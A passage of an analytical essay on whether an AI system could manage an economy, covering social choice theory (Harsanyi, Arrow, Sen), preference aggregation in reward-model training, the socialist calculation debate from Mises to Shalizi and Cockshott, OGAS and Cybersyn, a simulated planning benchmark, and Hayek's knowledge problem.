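The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who would benefit equally from it. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better, because the theory values the toss at the average of the two outcomes. Yet many people think the toss is better, since it gives both patients a chance. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak versions of this concern conflict with independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that produces the averaging.

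Harsanyi replied that a society should be at least as rational as its members. A planner that prefers tossing a coin to giving someone the kidney outright also seems bound to want another toss when the coin lands in Ann's favour, and so would never hand over the kidney. The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance. Expected utility theory can allow for this if the planner treats "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney because the manager chose her" as different outcomes. But then the planner has to value how it decides, and a list of well-being scores might not contain that information. Other planners might drop the second premise. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Yves Sprumont did so in 2013 and derived an egalitarian rule.

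Sen and the economist John Weymark made a different objection, that VNM utilities may not measure well-being at all. They represent how people choose between gambles, and a cautious person's choices depend on her attitude to risk as well as on how good the prizes are. Suppose Ann's VNM utility is the logarithm of her well-being. She would prefer a certain well-being of 31 to an even chance of 90 or 10. If everyone is like her, Harsanyi's sum of VNM utilities is a sum of logarithms of well-being, so the society picks policy B, whereas it would pick A if VNM utility equalled well-being. The theorem is consistent with both cases, so it supports utilitarianism only with the extra assumption that VNM utility matches well-being.

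Harsanyi's defenders have answered in at least two ways. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start with a classical utilitarian who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding up well-being. They assume this ranking can be extended to lotteries while obeying Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that, if what people want is diverse enough, the utilitarian's well-being numbers must then be VNM utilities. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must rank policies by a weighted sum of the same numbers. Fleurbaey and Mongin don't claim to have shown that the weights are equal.

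A critic can reject the assumption about lotteries. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) obtains a similar match between VNM utility and another scale, Alt's utility, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that the two concepts are so different that an axiom forcing them to coincide may be too strong.

Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. She argues that before decision theory, people who spoke of well-being had not settled how to compare the sizes of different improvements, so there was no exact quantity for VNM utility to misrepresent. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to use choices about risk to make "well-being" precise. She accepts that his theorem gives at most a weighted sum.

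Her account explains why Harsanyi and Sen kept talking past each other, but the choice of scale still matters. HM Treasury's guidance counts every one-point rise in life satisfaction equally, but a scale based on people's choices about risk could easily weigh them differently. A manager would have to use one scale or the other, and Cara could lose 15 points of well-being as a result.

### Arrow's theorem and the price of comparing people

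A manager might try to avoid these numbers by asking people only to rank the options. If Ann, Ben and Cara each vote for what is best for themselves, policy B beats both A and C by two votes to one. But majorities are not always so consistent. Suppose the three have to choose between a hospital, a school and a railway:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hospital | School | Railway |
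| Ben | School | Railway | Hospital |
| Cara | Railway | Hospital | School |

Ann and Cara prefer the hospital to the school. Ann and Ben prefer the school to the railway. Ben and Cara prefer the railway to the hospital. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the first vote is between the hospital and the school, the hospital wins and then loses to the railway. If the first vote is between the school and the railway, the school wins and then loses to the hospital.

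In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a rule that would turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, and set these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It compares every pair of options, and if it puts the hospital above the school and the school above the railway, it puts the hospital above the railway.
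- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No one is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become society's.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all of them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual conclusion that a society that wants to avoid dictators, oligarchs and vetoes has to relax independence. Many rules then become available, but they can produce different winners from the same ballots. In the paper's example, with 23 voters and three options, C wins under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and B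 wins under ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in a cycle.

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought, in words quoted by *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If he was wrong about that, there is a way out. Suppose the manager knows how much each option would be worth to each person:

| | Hospital | School | Railway |
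|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 23 | 10 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the school now wins clearly. Adding up comparable numbers always gives a consistent ranking with no dictator, and the scores for the hospital and the school do not depend on the railway.

The drawback is that somebody has to say how Cara's points compare with Ann's and Ben's. The school comes out best if one of her points is worth less than six of theirs, the hospital if it is worth six to nine, and the railway if it is worth more than nine, so the comparison doesn't have to be exact. Parents and nurses make rough comparisons of this kind every day, and few people would call it meaningless to say that a broken leg hurts one person more than a scratch hurts another. Harsanyi thought we make these comparisons by imagining ourselves with the other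 person's circumstances and tastes.

The formulas require different comparisons between people. Using the sum means comparing how much Ann and Cara would gain, but not which of them is better off. Maximin requires only identifying who is worst off. The sum of logarithms requires both kinds of comparison and a meaningful zero. When the manager adds up WELLBYs, personal habits such as never giving a 10 may average out in a large population, but not if a whole region or language group shares them. If people in one region habitually avoid the ends of the scale, their improvements will look small and the manager will spend its money elsewhere. Asking for numbers also rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings can be manipulated too, since by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem almost every voting rule sometimes rewards insincere votes.

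### A conflict between the Pareto principle and liberty

Sen showed in 1970 that the Pareto principle, which seems the safest of these conditions, can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. In his example, two people have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. One is a prude who would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his impressionable neighbour read it. The neighbour would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy the thought of the prude having to read it even more. The neighbour's last choice is for nobody to read it.

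Respecting liberty seems to mean letting each man choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude would rather nobody read it, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The neighbour would rather read it himself, so the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so by the Pareto principle the prude reading it ranks higher. Each option now ranks below another, so none is best. Sen proved that no rule that works for all sets of preferences can both respect the Pareto principle and give at least two people a private choice of this kind.

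One reply is that the prude could agree to read the book if the neighbour agrees not to. Sen doubted that they would want a contract so intrusive to enforce, since somebody would have to check that the prude was reading. Another reply is that the manager could ignore preferences about other people's private lives, but it would then have to decide which preferences are meddlesome. Nozick proposed settling rights first, so that people make their own private choices and society ranks only the options that remain.

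Nozick's approach would suit an AI manager best, because none of the four formulas contains anything about liberty. A manager maximising total well-being would ban a minority's religion if it upset so many people that a ban raised the total. A manager following maximin would reject the ban if it left believers worst off, but would impose it if the most distressed person in the country were someone intolerant of the religion. A society that wants to protect a private choice has to keep it out of the manager's control, and accept that everyone may sometimes prefer a different result.

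### What happens when AI systems combine preferences

AI companies already face a small version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, and a second system called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training then steers the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that when people disagree, this process in effect combines their preferences by an opaque rule. They proposed making the rule explicit. Developers could ask a jury to rank the same answers and combine the rankings by a rule chosen in advance, or they could predict how a representative population would rate each answer and apply a social welfare function to the ratings.

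*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research showing that, with unlimited data and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the standard training method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may be sensible for a chatbot, but it is still an unstated choice about how to treat minorities.

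The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies of an option. Suppose three of five voters prefer a hospital to a railway, so the hospital wins by 3 points to 2. If a slightly worse plan for the same railway is added, and everyone ranks it just below the original, the original railway plan beats the hospital by 7 points to 6, even though no voter has changed their preference between those two. A chatbot can easily produce many versions of one answer, and an AI manager that drafted the options for a vote could do the same with policies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options in crowded groups, but somebody has to define when two options are similar.

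Real reward models also have to generalise from limited data, and this can break the Pareto principle. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model scoring answers by a fixed set of features can rank one answer above another even when everyone preferred the other. The model has to fit all the comparisons at once, and may get a unanimous one wrong in order to fit the rest. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

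The survey's most relevant result for an AI manager is that one comparison from each person doesn't show how strongly people feel. The manager could not distinguish a population that hardly cares from one that is bitterly split, since both divide evenly, and no amount of computing power would change that. Strength of feeling can determine which answer is better. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying utilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, ranks the first higher. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person would be enough to optimise any social welfare function. The manager would therefore have to ask better questions before it could apply a formula that favours the worse off.

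Some researchers avoid scores altogether. A maximal lottery, for example, chooses at random between options, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture would beat it on average in a majority vote. In the cycle above, it would give the hospital, the school and the railway a one-in-three chance each. Halpern and colleagues report that when each person makes a single comparison, this method limits the worst possible loss of total welfare about as well as any method can. Chatbots can give varied answers, or developers can train different models for different groups. But a country can't choose a new tax code at random each day, and Conitzer and colleagues note that a federal government may want a single system for all its citizens.

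### Whether optimisation can be apolitical

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that some enthusiasts reason in a circle when they hope AI will find solutions to social problems that are above politics. He compares three tasks. When the task is to predict when a machine will break down, people agree on the goal and don't much mind how the system reaches it. Most people also want pupils to learn more, but they disagree about how to teach them and how much data to collect. When the task is to make "better" political decisions, they disagree about what "better" means. That disagreement is political, and somebody has to settle it before the system can optimise anything, so the system can't be what settles it.

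Experiments show how easily a political choice can pass for a technical one. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the set of rules that would make a simulated society of six AI agents most stable. The researchers chose the weights in the stability score, which was 0.5 times productivity, plus 0.3 times the share of agents who survived, minus 0.2 times the amount of conflict. A constitution written by an AI model scored 0.332, with productivity of 51% and conflict of 9%. One that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, with productivity of 30% and no conflict. The second constitution would have scored higher if the researchers had given conflict more than about 2.3 times the weight of productivity, instead of 0.4 times.

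Kumar and colleagues say that the survival term reflects Rawls's concern for the worst off, but it measures an average. The simulation always eliminated at least four of the six agents, so if elimination is the worst outcome, judging each constitution by its worst-off agent, as maximin does, would have given them all the same score. The AI Economist, an AI system for setting taxes, also pursued objectives its designers had picked.

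Rehak is right that optimisation needs a goal from outside, and the example of Ann, Ben and Cara supports him, because the same facts produced three different winners. But his argument has a limit. In Kumar and colleagues' simulation, the constitution that the search eventually found had productivity of 91%, no conflict and as many survivors as its rivals, so it would rank first with any positive weights. A manager could look for policies that are better for everyone, or that do well on every formula citizens take seriously, and discard the rest before anyone had agreed on ε. Governments probably miss many such policies. Once the manager had adopted them all, any further change would help some people and harm others.

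A manager could also try to learn the objective from the public. That would still leave a political choice, because the manager would need a rule for combining people's answers, and a vote on that rule would need a rule of its own. Human governments face the same regress, and they stop it with a constitution or an election that most people accept. A parliament that set ε at 1 would be making a contestable decision, but the next parliament could change it. If the manager set ε itself, the decision would be just as political, but the citizens it left worse off could not vote the manager out.

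## Whether a computer could calculate the plan

An AI manager with settled ways to measure well-being and to weigh one person's against another's would still have to decide how much steel to make and which factories should get it. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone can make such decisions well without markets, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. The first half of the debate is about whether planners could work out a good plan if they had all the facts. Friedrich Hayek later raised the separate objection that they could never gather the facts.

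### Mises and Lange on prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He assumed that the planners knew what people wanted, and that consumers could trade with each other. If the state gives everyone the same coupons, a teetotaller will swap his beer for something he likes, and beer will get a price. But the state owns all the mines, machines and factories, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no prices.

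His example is a new railway line, which would make some goods cheaper to transport but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. A private company can compare the savings with the costs in money. The planners have only a list of hours and tonnes, and cannot tell whether saving 1,000 hours of haulage is worth 50 tonnes of iron. They can still order the line, but they would have to guess whether it is worthwhile, as they would for every other project.

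Some socialists wanted to count costs in hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example of two products that each take ten hours to make. The first takes eight hours of work plus two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to obtain. The second takes nine hours of work plus one unit of the same material. Counted in labour, the products cost the same, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

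Mises showed that planners need a common unit for scarce inputs and that markets provide one, but not that only markets could. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already shown in 1908 that planners could in principle find efficient prices by solving a system of equations, if they knew every way of producing every good (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024, *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*).

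In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to find the prices without solving the equations first. A Central Planning Board would announce a price for every input. Managers of state enterprises would keep their costs as low as possible and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of any input that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up. According to the introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Lange expected incomes to be more equal than in real markets, because nobody would live off capital, and he expected investment to stop following short-term swings of opinion. By 1967 he was describing the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

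For decades, many economists thought Lange had won the debate with Mises. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe a later reading in which the two were addressing different problems. Lange explained how prices could settle when techniques and tastes stay the same, whereas Mises was worried about an economy in which both keep changing. Mises had conceded that planners might cope if nothing ever changed. Lange's board could respond to changes, but only as fast as it noticed shortages and revised its prices.

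### Kantorovich's shadow prices

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found another way to derive prices in 1939, while working on a production problem for the plywood industry. His method, linear programming, finds the most valuable plan the available resources allow if all the relationships are proportional, so that twice the output takes twice the inputs.

Suppose a small economy makes ploughs and clocks from labour and steel:

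| | Labour | Steel | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plough | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One clock | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total available | 10 | 11 | |

If x is the number of ploughs and y the number of clocks, the planner has to maximise 3x + 4y while keeping x + 2y at or below 10 (labour) and 2x + y at or below 11 (steel). A clock is worth more than a plough, but making only clocks uses up the labour after five, worth 20 in total, and leaves six units of steel. Making only ploughs uses up the steel after 5.5, worth 16.5. The best plan uses up both resources, so x + 2y = 10 and 2x + y = 11, which gives x = 4 and y = 3, worth 24.

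The same calculation gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the planner's objective would rise with one more unit of it. With 11 units of labour instead of 10, the best plan is 3⅔ ploughs and 3⅔ clocks, and its value rises from 24 to 25⅔, so the shadow price of labour is 5/3. With 12 units of steel instead of 11, and labour still at 10, the best plan is worth 24⅔, so the shadow price of steel is 2/3.

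Shadow prices also prove that the plan is the best one. Multiplying the labour limit by 5/3 and the steel limit by 2/3, then adding the results, gives 3x + 4y ≤ 24. No plan can therefore be worth more than 24, so the planner does not need to check the alternatives.

Labour and steel now have a common unit, although nobody has traded either. Ploughs yield 3 per unit of labour and clocks only 2, so a planner who counted only labour would have made nothing but ploughs and ended up with 16.5. So Mises was right about the danger of counting only labour, but wrong to think that only a market could supply a better measure.

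However, shadow prices depend on the values the planner starts with. If a clock were worth 7, the best plan would be five clocks and no ploughs, and the shadow price of steel would be zero because some would be left over. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) points out that Kantorovich avoided choosing the values by asking for as much as possible of a "given assortment", such as three nappies for every towel. But then somebody has to choose the assortment. An AI manager would need to get these values from consumers' purchases or from its social welfare function.

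### How separate producers could reach the plan

At the shadow prices, the inputs for a plough cost 5/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3, and those for a clock cost 2 × 5/3 + 2/3 = 4, so both products break even. Suppose a workshop is considering making kettles, which are worth 2 and need one unit of each input. A kettle would cost 7/3, so the workshop would lose money and should leave the labour and steel to others. It can work this out from the two input prices, without seeing the rest of the plan. If a kettle were worth 3, the workshop would make a profit, which would mean that the plan should change.

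Lange's board could find these prices by trial and error. If it starts by charging 1 for each unit of labour or steel, a clock costs 3 to make and sells for 4, while a plough only breaks even. Everyone then wants to make clocks, so labour runs short and steel piles up. The board raises the price of labour and lowers the price of steel, and keeps adjusting them until they are close to 5/3 and 2/3.

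However, at exactly the right prices, a plough maker breaks even whether it makes four ploughs or four hundred. The prices rule out making kettles but don't determine how many ploughs to make, so the board would have to watch stocks or set some quantities directly. The problem is smaller where each extra unit costs more than the last, because each producer then has a definite point at which to stop.

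McAllester applies Kantorovich's result to his fully automated economy. He separates consumer goods, which have market prices, from internal goods, such as car engines that are never sold separately. His version of the theorem says that a plan is optimal if and only if the internal goods can have shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Optimal here means only that no small change would improve the plan. For example, if a car sells for 100 and needs an engine plus 40 worth of other inputs, the engine's shadow price is 60. An idle plant that could make the engine from inputs worth 50 would make a profit at that price, so it should be running.

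An AI system could therefore reach the same allocation either by running a fully automated economy as a single plan or by letting many AI agents pursue profit at the right prices. McAllester describes such central optimisation as essentially equivalent to a free market. This equivalence doesn't show that either arrangement is better, so a designer would have to choose on other grounds, such as how quickly each reacts to a breakdown or how easily people can inspect it.

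The theorem also describes a final plan without saying how to reach it, and a plan that no small change improves may still be worse than a very different one. As production changed, consumer prices would change too, so the system would have to keep measuring them while its agents made temporary profits and losses. McAllester warns that any procedure for adjusting production must keep following what people pay for. He also thinks purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he leaves fairness out of the model.

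Full automation would not by itself end scarcity, because land, energy and steel would still be limited. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a follow-up to his first essay, Shalizi notes that shadow prices would fall to zero only if the economy could produce everything people wanted. In the example, people who wanted just two ploughs and two clocks would need six units of each input and could take what they liked.

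### How computing time grows

The example with ploughs and clocks took a few lines of arithmetic, but a real economy has millions of products. Shalizi, a statistician, looked at how the calculation time grows with the size of the problem. For the best methods he knew, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough was proportional to (m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε), where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits, such as the supply of steel, and ε is the error that planners will accept. If m grows in proportion to n, the time grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

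The Soviet Union had about 12 million products in 1983, counting each type of ball-bearing separately. Shalizi assumed, generously for 2012, that a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With a thousand places there would be 12 billion quantities, and calculating one plan would take about a thousand years.

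Faster computers would shorten this, but by the same formula, a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about seven times as many quantities in the same time. Accepting an error of one part in a thousand, instead of one in a million, would only halve the time. Calculating only the prices and leaving the rest to firms would be no quicker by any method Shalizi knew, so Parson's Price Max, which sets every price itself, would need about as much computing power as Quantity Max.

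Fixed costs make planning harder still. Suppose a flight costs 100 to run and 20 passengers would each get a benefit of 8 from it. The flight is worth running because the total benefit is 160. But an extra passenger adds almost nothing to the cost, so if the fare equals that added cost, the airline loses nearly 100 and cancels the flight. The planner therefore can't rely on prices alone and has to compare whole plans with and without the flight. With 40 such yes-or-no decisions, there are about a trillion combinations. Software can often find good answers without trying them all, but no general method is known to do so quickly in every case. Markets have trouble with fixed costs too, and often end up with monopolies, so this difficulty is not an argument for leaving everything to them.

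Shalizi's formula is an upper limit for any linear problem of a given size, and real economies might have features that make the problem easier. He says the difficulties are of scale, not principle. They apply to calculating a whole plan, not to every kind of intervention. A central bank, for instance, sets a few important prices and leaves the rest to the market. Parson's Pigovian Max would intervene much more often than a central bank, but it too would start from prices that buyers and sellers had agreed on.

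### Cockshott and Cottrell's faster method

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have long argued that planning is computable. They note that Mises based part of his case on the limits of "the mind of one man alone", and those limits are weak evidence of what a computer can do. They also question whether a planner needs a common unit to compare options, since a butterfly's nervous system chooses between wing movements with different costs and benefits without doing arithmetic. For practical planning, though, they propose to count costs in labour time and use consumers' choices to adjust production.

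They argue that a plan can be calculated quickly because most products use only a few others as direct inputs. A nappy needs fabric, electricity and machine time, but no tractors. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990), Cockshott used this to speed up the calculation. According to Shalizi, the time grows only in proportion to the number of goods if each has about the same number of inputs, so a thousand times more goods would take a thousand times as long, not 30 billion times. With 12 billion goods and a hundred inputs each, one pass through the data would need 1.2 trillion multiplications, which a large data centre could manage easily.

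Shalizi replied that this is a different problem. Cockshott's method takes a list of desired outputs as given, with one way to make each. Anyone can quickly work out that an order for four ploughs and three clocks needs 10 units of labour and 11 of steel. The hard part is finding out whether four and three are the best numbers, and whether ploughs should be made by another method that uses less steel and more labour.

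Cottrell and Cockshott say the method also adjusts the plan to fit limited stocks of machinery and other means of production. It still needs the list of outputs first. Planners could start with last year's output, see which goods ran out, and revise the list, so the method would be useful even if it never found the best plan. Shalizi's argument is stronger against a manager that claims to have found the best plan than against one that tries to improve the current plan.

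He did consider planners who accept the first plan above some threshold. He suspected that this would be no easier than finding the best plan, because planners could find the best plan by repeatedly raising the threshold. But that shows only that some thresholds must be hard to reach, probably those near the best plan. The threshold for beating an existing economy, with its unemployment and monopolies, might be much lower.

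Another way to save time is to split the problem up. If a thousand regions could plan separately, each would have 12 million quantities and, on Shalizi's assumption, would need one second. But the regions share workers, trains and steel, and separate plans could use the same steel twice. George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method in 1960 that deals with this. It sets provisional prices for shared resources, calculates each region's plan using those prices, and then revises the prices. This resembles the trial and error of Lange's board, but it happens inside a computer before anybody builds anything.

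Such methods work best when the parts have few links between them and the planners already know where to make the divisions. Finding a good division is itself a hard computing problem. If planners ignore the remaining links to save time, Shalizi observes, each part behaves much like a firm, and the mismatches between parts look like the disorder of a market. He also cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people trading in pairs can get close to balanced prices in a time that grows as n². A thousand times more goods would then take a million times as long, a much smaller increase than under n^3.5, but the final prices depend on who trades with whom along the way.

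### OGAS and Cybersyn

Two governments considered using computer networks to run their economies before the technology was ready. From 1962, the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted OGAS, a network that would have linked a computing centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones at factories and offices. It was meant to collect economic data continuously and help planners revise their instructions, and Glushkov hoped that electronic accounts would eventually replace cash. The Finance Ministry and other departments resisted, and in 1970 the Soviet leadership refused to fund the full network. Ministries built their own systems, which often couldn't exchange data. Because the full network was never built, OGAS didn't show whether the calculations would have worked.

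Chile got further with Cybersyn, which the British management consultant Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in 1971. State factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago. A program checked the figures for unusual changes, such as a sudden fall in output, and warned the factory's managers first. If they couldn't fix the problem, the warning went to higher officials, who decided what to do. Officials also used the telex network to move supplies during a national strike by truck owners in 1972. The 1973 coup ended the project.

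Cybersyn was mainly a system for monitoring factories and sending messages between them. People made the decisions, and nobody used it to calculate the best plan for the whole economy. Its usefulness during the strike supports the case for fast communication in a crisis, but it is little evidence about whether linear programming could plan an economy.

### A simulated contest between a planner and two markets

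*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares planning and markets more directly, using artificial economies with 150 sectors that supply one another. The planner receives demand figures with an average error of about 3%, calculates how much each sector should produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, 140 firms adjust their output over ten rounds while prices respond to shortages. An augmented market has smoother prices and more protection against shortages. A separate part of the program scores each system on 11 kinds of loss, such as unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution, and combines the scores using 25 sets of weights.

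| | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in ten training economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Mean loss in five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat the augmented market in every economy, under every set of weights. It also won in another hundred economies, and a search for shocks that would reverse the result found none. But Fernández Salguero concedes that the design favours the planner:

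- Market firms ignore the production network. The planner uses it to work out what each sector must supply to the others, while the firms never buy inputs from one another.
- In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7%, have no firm at all, and no firm can enter them however high the price goes.
- The program sets the planner's rights violations to zero, so no shock could make it do badly on rights.
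- A built-in rule raises the planner's supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand when capacity permits. The markets have no such rule.

The third and fourth flaws matter more than they may seem to, because the program gives extra weight to just two losses, unmet essential demand and rights violations. The scoring also counts total output as if all of it reached consumers. Suppose consumers want 100 units of electricity and factories need another 50. If the planner produces only 100 and factories use 50, consumers are 50 short, but the program would record no shortage. Simulating more economies can't correct these problems, since they all have the same rules.

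The benchmark's test of honesty is weak too. It has 1,500 simulated participants exaggerate their needs by between 15% and 140%, and penalises each according to the gap between their report and an audit estimate. On average, they end up worse off than if they had told the truth. Fernández Salguero had called this a Groves-style mechanism, after a kind of payment rule that makes honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do, but he now accepts that it isn't one. All the participants lie at once, so the test doesn't show whether one person could gain by lying alone. They also can't corrupt the audit. Soviet managers, who regularly misreported what they could produce, had more options than the simulated participants do.

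The benchmark does show that some of the arithmetic is easy. A separate test with 2,600 linked sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. But that test also added up the inputs for a given list of goods, which Shalizi had agreed was easy. The planner in the simulation never searches for the best list or chooses between methods of production.

The program currently gives the planner the true production network, every sector's capacity and an average of the local information that a real planner would have to collect. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer contest, in which planners and firms would have to obtain inputs through the same network, pay to build new capacity, and learn about demand and technology from reports, prices and audits. He expects the planner would then win less often.

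## Whether the manager could obtain the knowledge it needs

Fernández Salguero gave his simulated planner most of its facts. A real AI manager would have to collect them, and Friedrich Hayek thought no central authority could do that. People now use his argument against centralised AI too. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog of DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines cited him in July 2026 and described the knowledge used in production as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately".

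That list mixes three different problems. Knowledge may be scattered among millions of people, people may have it without being able to put it into words, or nobody may have it until somebody tries something new. More data and faster computers would help a lot with scattered knowledge, less with skills that people can't describe, and least with facts that nobody has discovered yet.

### Scattered knowledge

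Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no one mind has all the facts needed to plan an economy, though he granted that planning would be a matter of pure logic if one did. He thought a body of experts might well be the best keepers of scientific knowledge, but that an economy also depends on countless facts about particular times and places, many of which are useful only briefly. For example, an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale, and a shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty.

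If nothing changed, a planner could take its time collecting these facts. Hayek pointed out that economic problems arise only because things change. When a supplier fails to deliver, for example, somebody has to find a replacement the same day.

Prices let people adjust to changes they know almost nothing about. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, tin becomes more expensive, so manufacturers use less of it and buy more of its substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, and their users economise too. Hayek agreed that even a single mind with all the data would need an index of scarcity for each resource, much like Kantorovich's shadow prices, but he objected that the planner would never have the data to calculate it.

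Part of this objection is weaker than it was in 1945. Hayek's planner relied on statistics, which lump together items that differ in quality and location, whereas a modern database can keep a separate record of each item. Much of what Hayek's shipper knew about empty holds could now be in such a database, and a manager that could read it could probably match cargoes to ships better than the shipper did. More computing power would help it find those matches before the ships sailed.

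As Shalizi showed, the extra detail multiplies the quantities to calculate, because the same coat in two cities counts as two goods. A database also contains only what somebody chose to record. Hayek's list of scattered facts included people's own purposes, whose relative importance only they know, so a manager could track every parcel of tin and still not know how much a given customer would mind going without it.

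### Skills that people can't describe

Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, he thought studying the theory of the motor car could never replace a driver's skill.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* applies the idea to a bank manager. A local business owner asks her for more time to repay a loan, and she senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but couldn't list these cues if asked. She chooses her questions as she goes, knows how business works in the town, and will suffer if she gets the decision wrong. A form sent to head office would leave out most of this.

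Driving weakens this argument, as the Cosmos Institute admits. It was a standard example of tacit skill for decades, and now some cars drive themselves. Polanyi was still right about the limits of theory, because developers trained these cars largely on data from driving, not on textbooks about it. But a machine may be able to copy a skill that nobody can describe, if somebody records enough of what skilled people do and how it turns out.

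The Cosmos Institute replies that driving takes place in a narrow physical setting, whereas the bank manager has to interpret another person, and that more processing power wouldn't close this gap. This goes too far. The bank needs a system that predicts which borrowers will repay, not one that experiences the meeting as she does. It could test the system by having both it and the manager make predictions, then waiting to see which borrowers repay. The Institute also observes that AI excels at chess but falters in games of social reasoning. That describes AI systems at one moment, and a reader commenting on the essay asked how long AI companies would take to master a good test of social reasoning if somebody built one.

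Lending is probably harder for an AI than driving because feedback is slower and scarcer. A car that brakes too late produces a record of the mistake within seconds, and a fleet of cars passes through similar junctions millions of times. A loan may take years to go bad, and by then the town's economy may have changed. The bank also never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. If an AI manager replaced every bank with one lending rule, there would be no other lenders whose results might expose its mistakes. It could make some loans at random to learn whether people its rule would reject would repay, but it would have to accept the losses.

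More data would therefore help most with skills that people use often and whose results appear quickly. Somebody would still have to decide what to record. The Cosmos Institute notes that a bank might keep the transcript of a meeting and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake. Video would narrow this gap, but it would not settle whether a good outcome means the bank got its money back or the business survived.

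### Facts that nobody has discovered yet

Hayek also argued, in a 1968 lecture translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), that firms compete partly to find out which goods people will want and which methods are cheapest. He thought competition would be pointless if everyone already knew what to produce and how, just as nobody would hold a race if they knew who was going to win. Even a willing worker couldn't give the authorities a full list of her skills, because many of them are abilities to notice things, and she learns what is worth noticing only when prices show what others want.

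Hayek conceded that an economy would produce more if everything that anyone knew or could learn were available at one central point and could be entered into a computer. But he thought it unfair to judge markets against this standard, because no known method could meet it. His conclusion therefore depends partly on which methods are available, and better technology could change it.

Some of his followers make a stronger claim. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* (2025), a review of a book by the economists Boettke, Candela and Truitt, argues that the data a planner needs don't exist unless people buy and sell the means of production. Kantorovich's method partly answers this, since it calculated prices for labour and steel that nobody had traded at. But it started from a fixed list of products and methods, and competition keeps changing that list.

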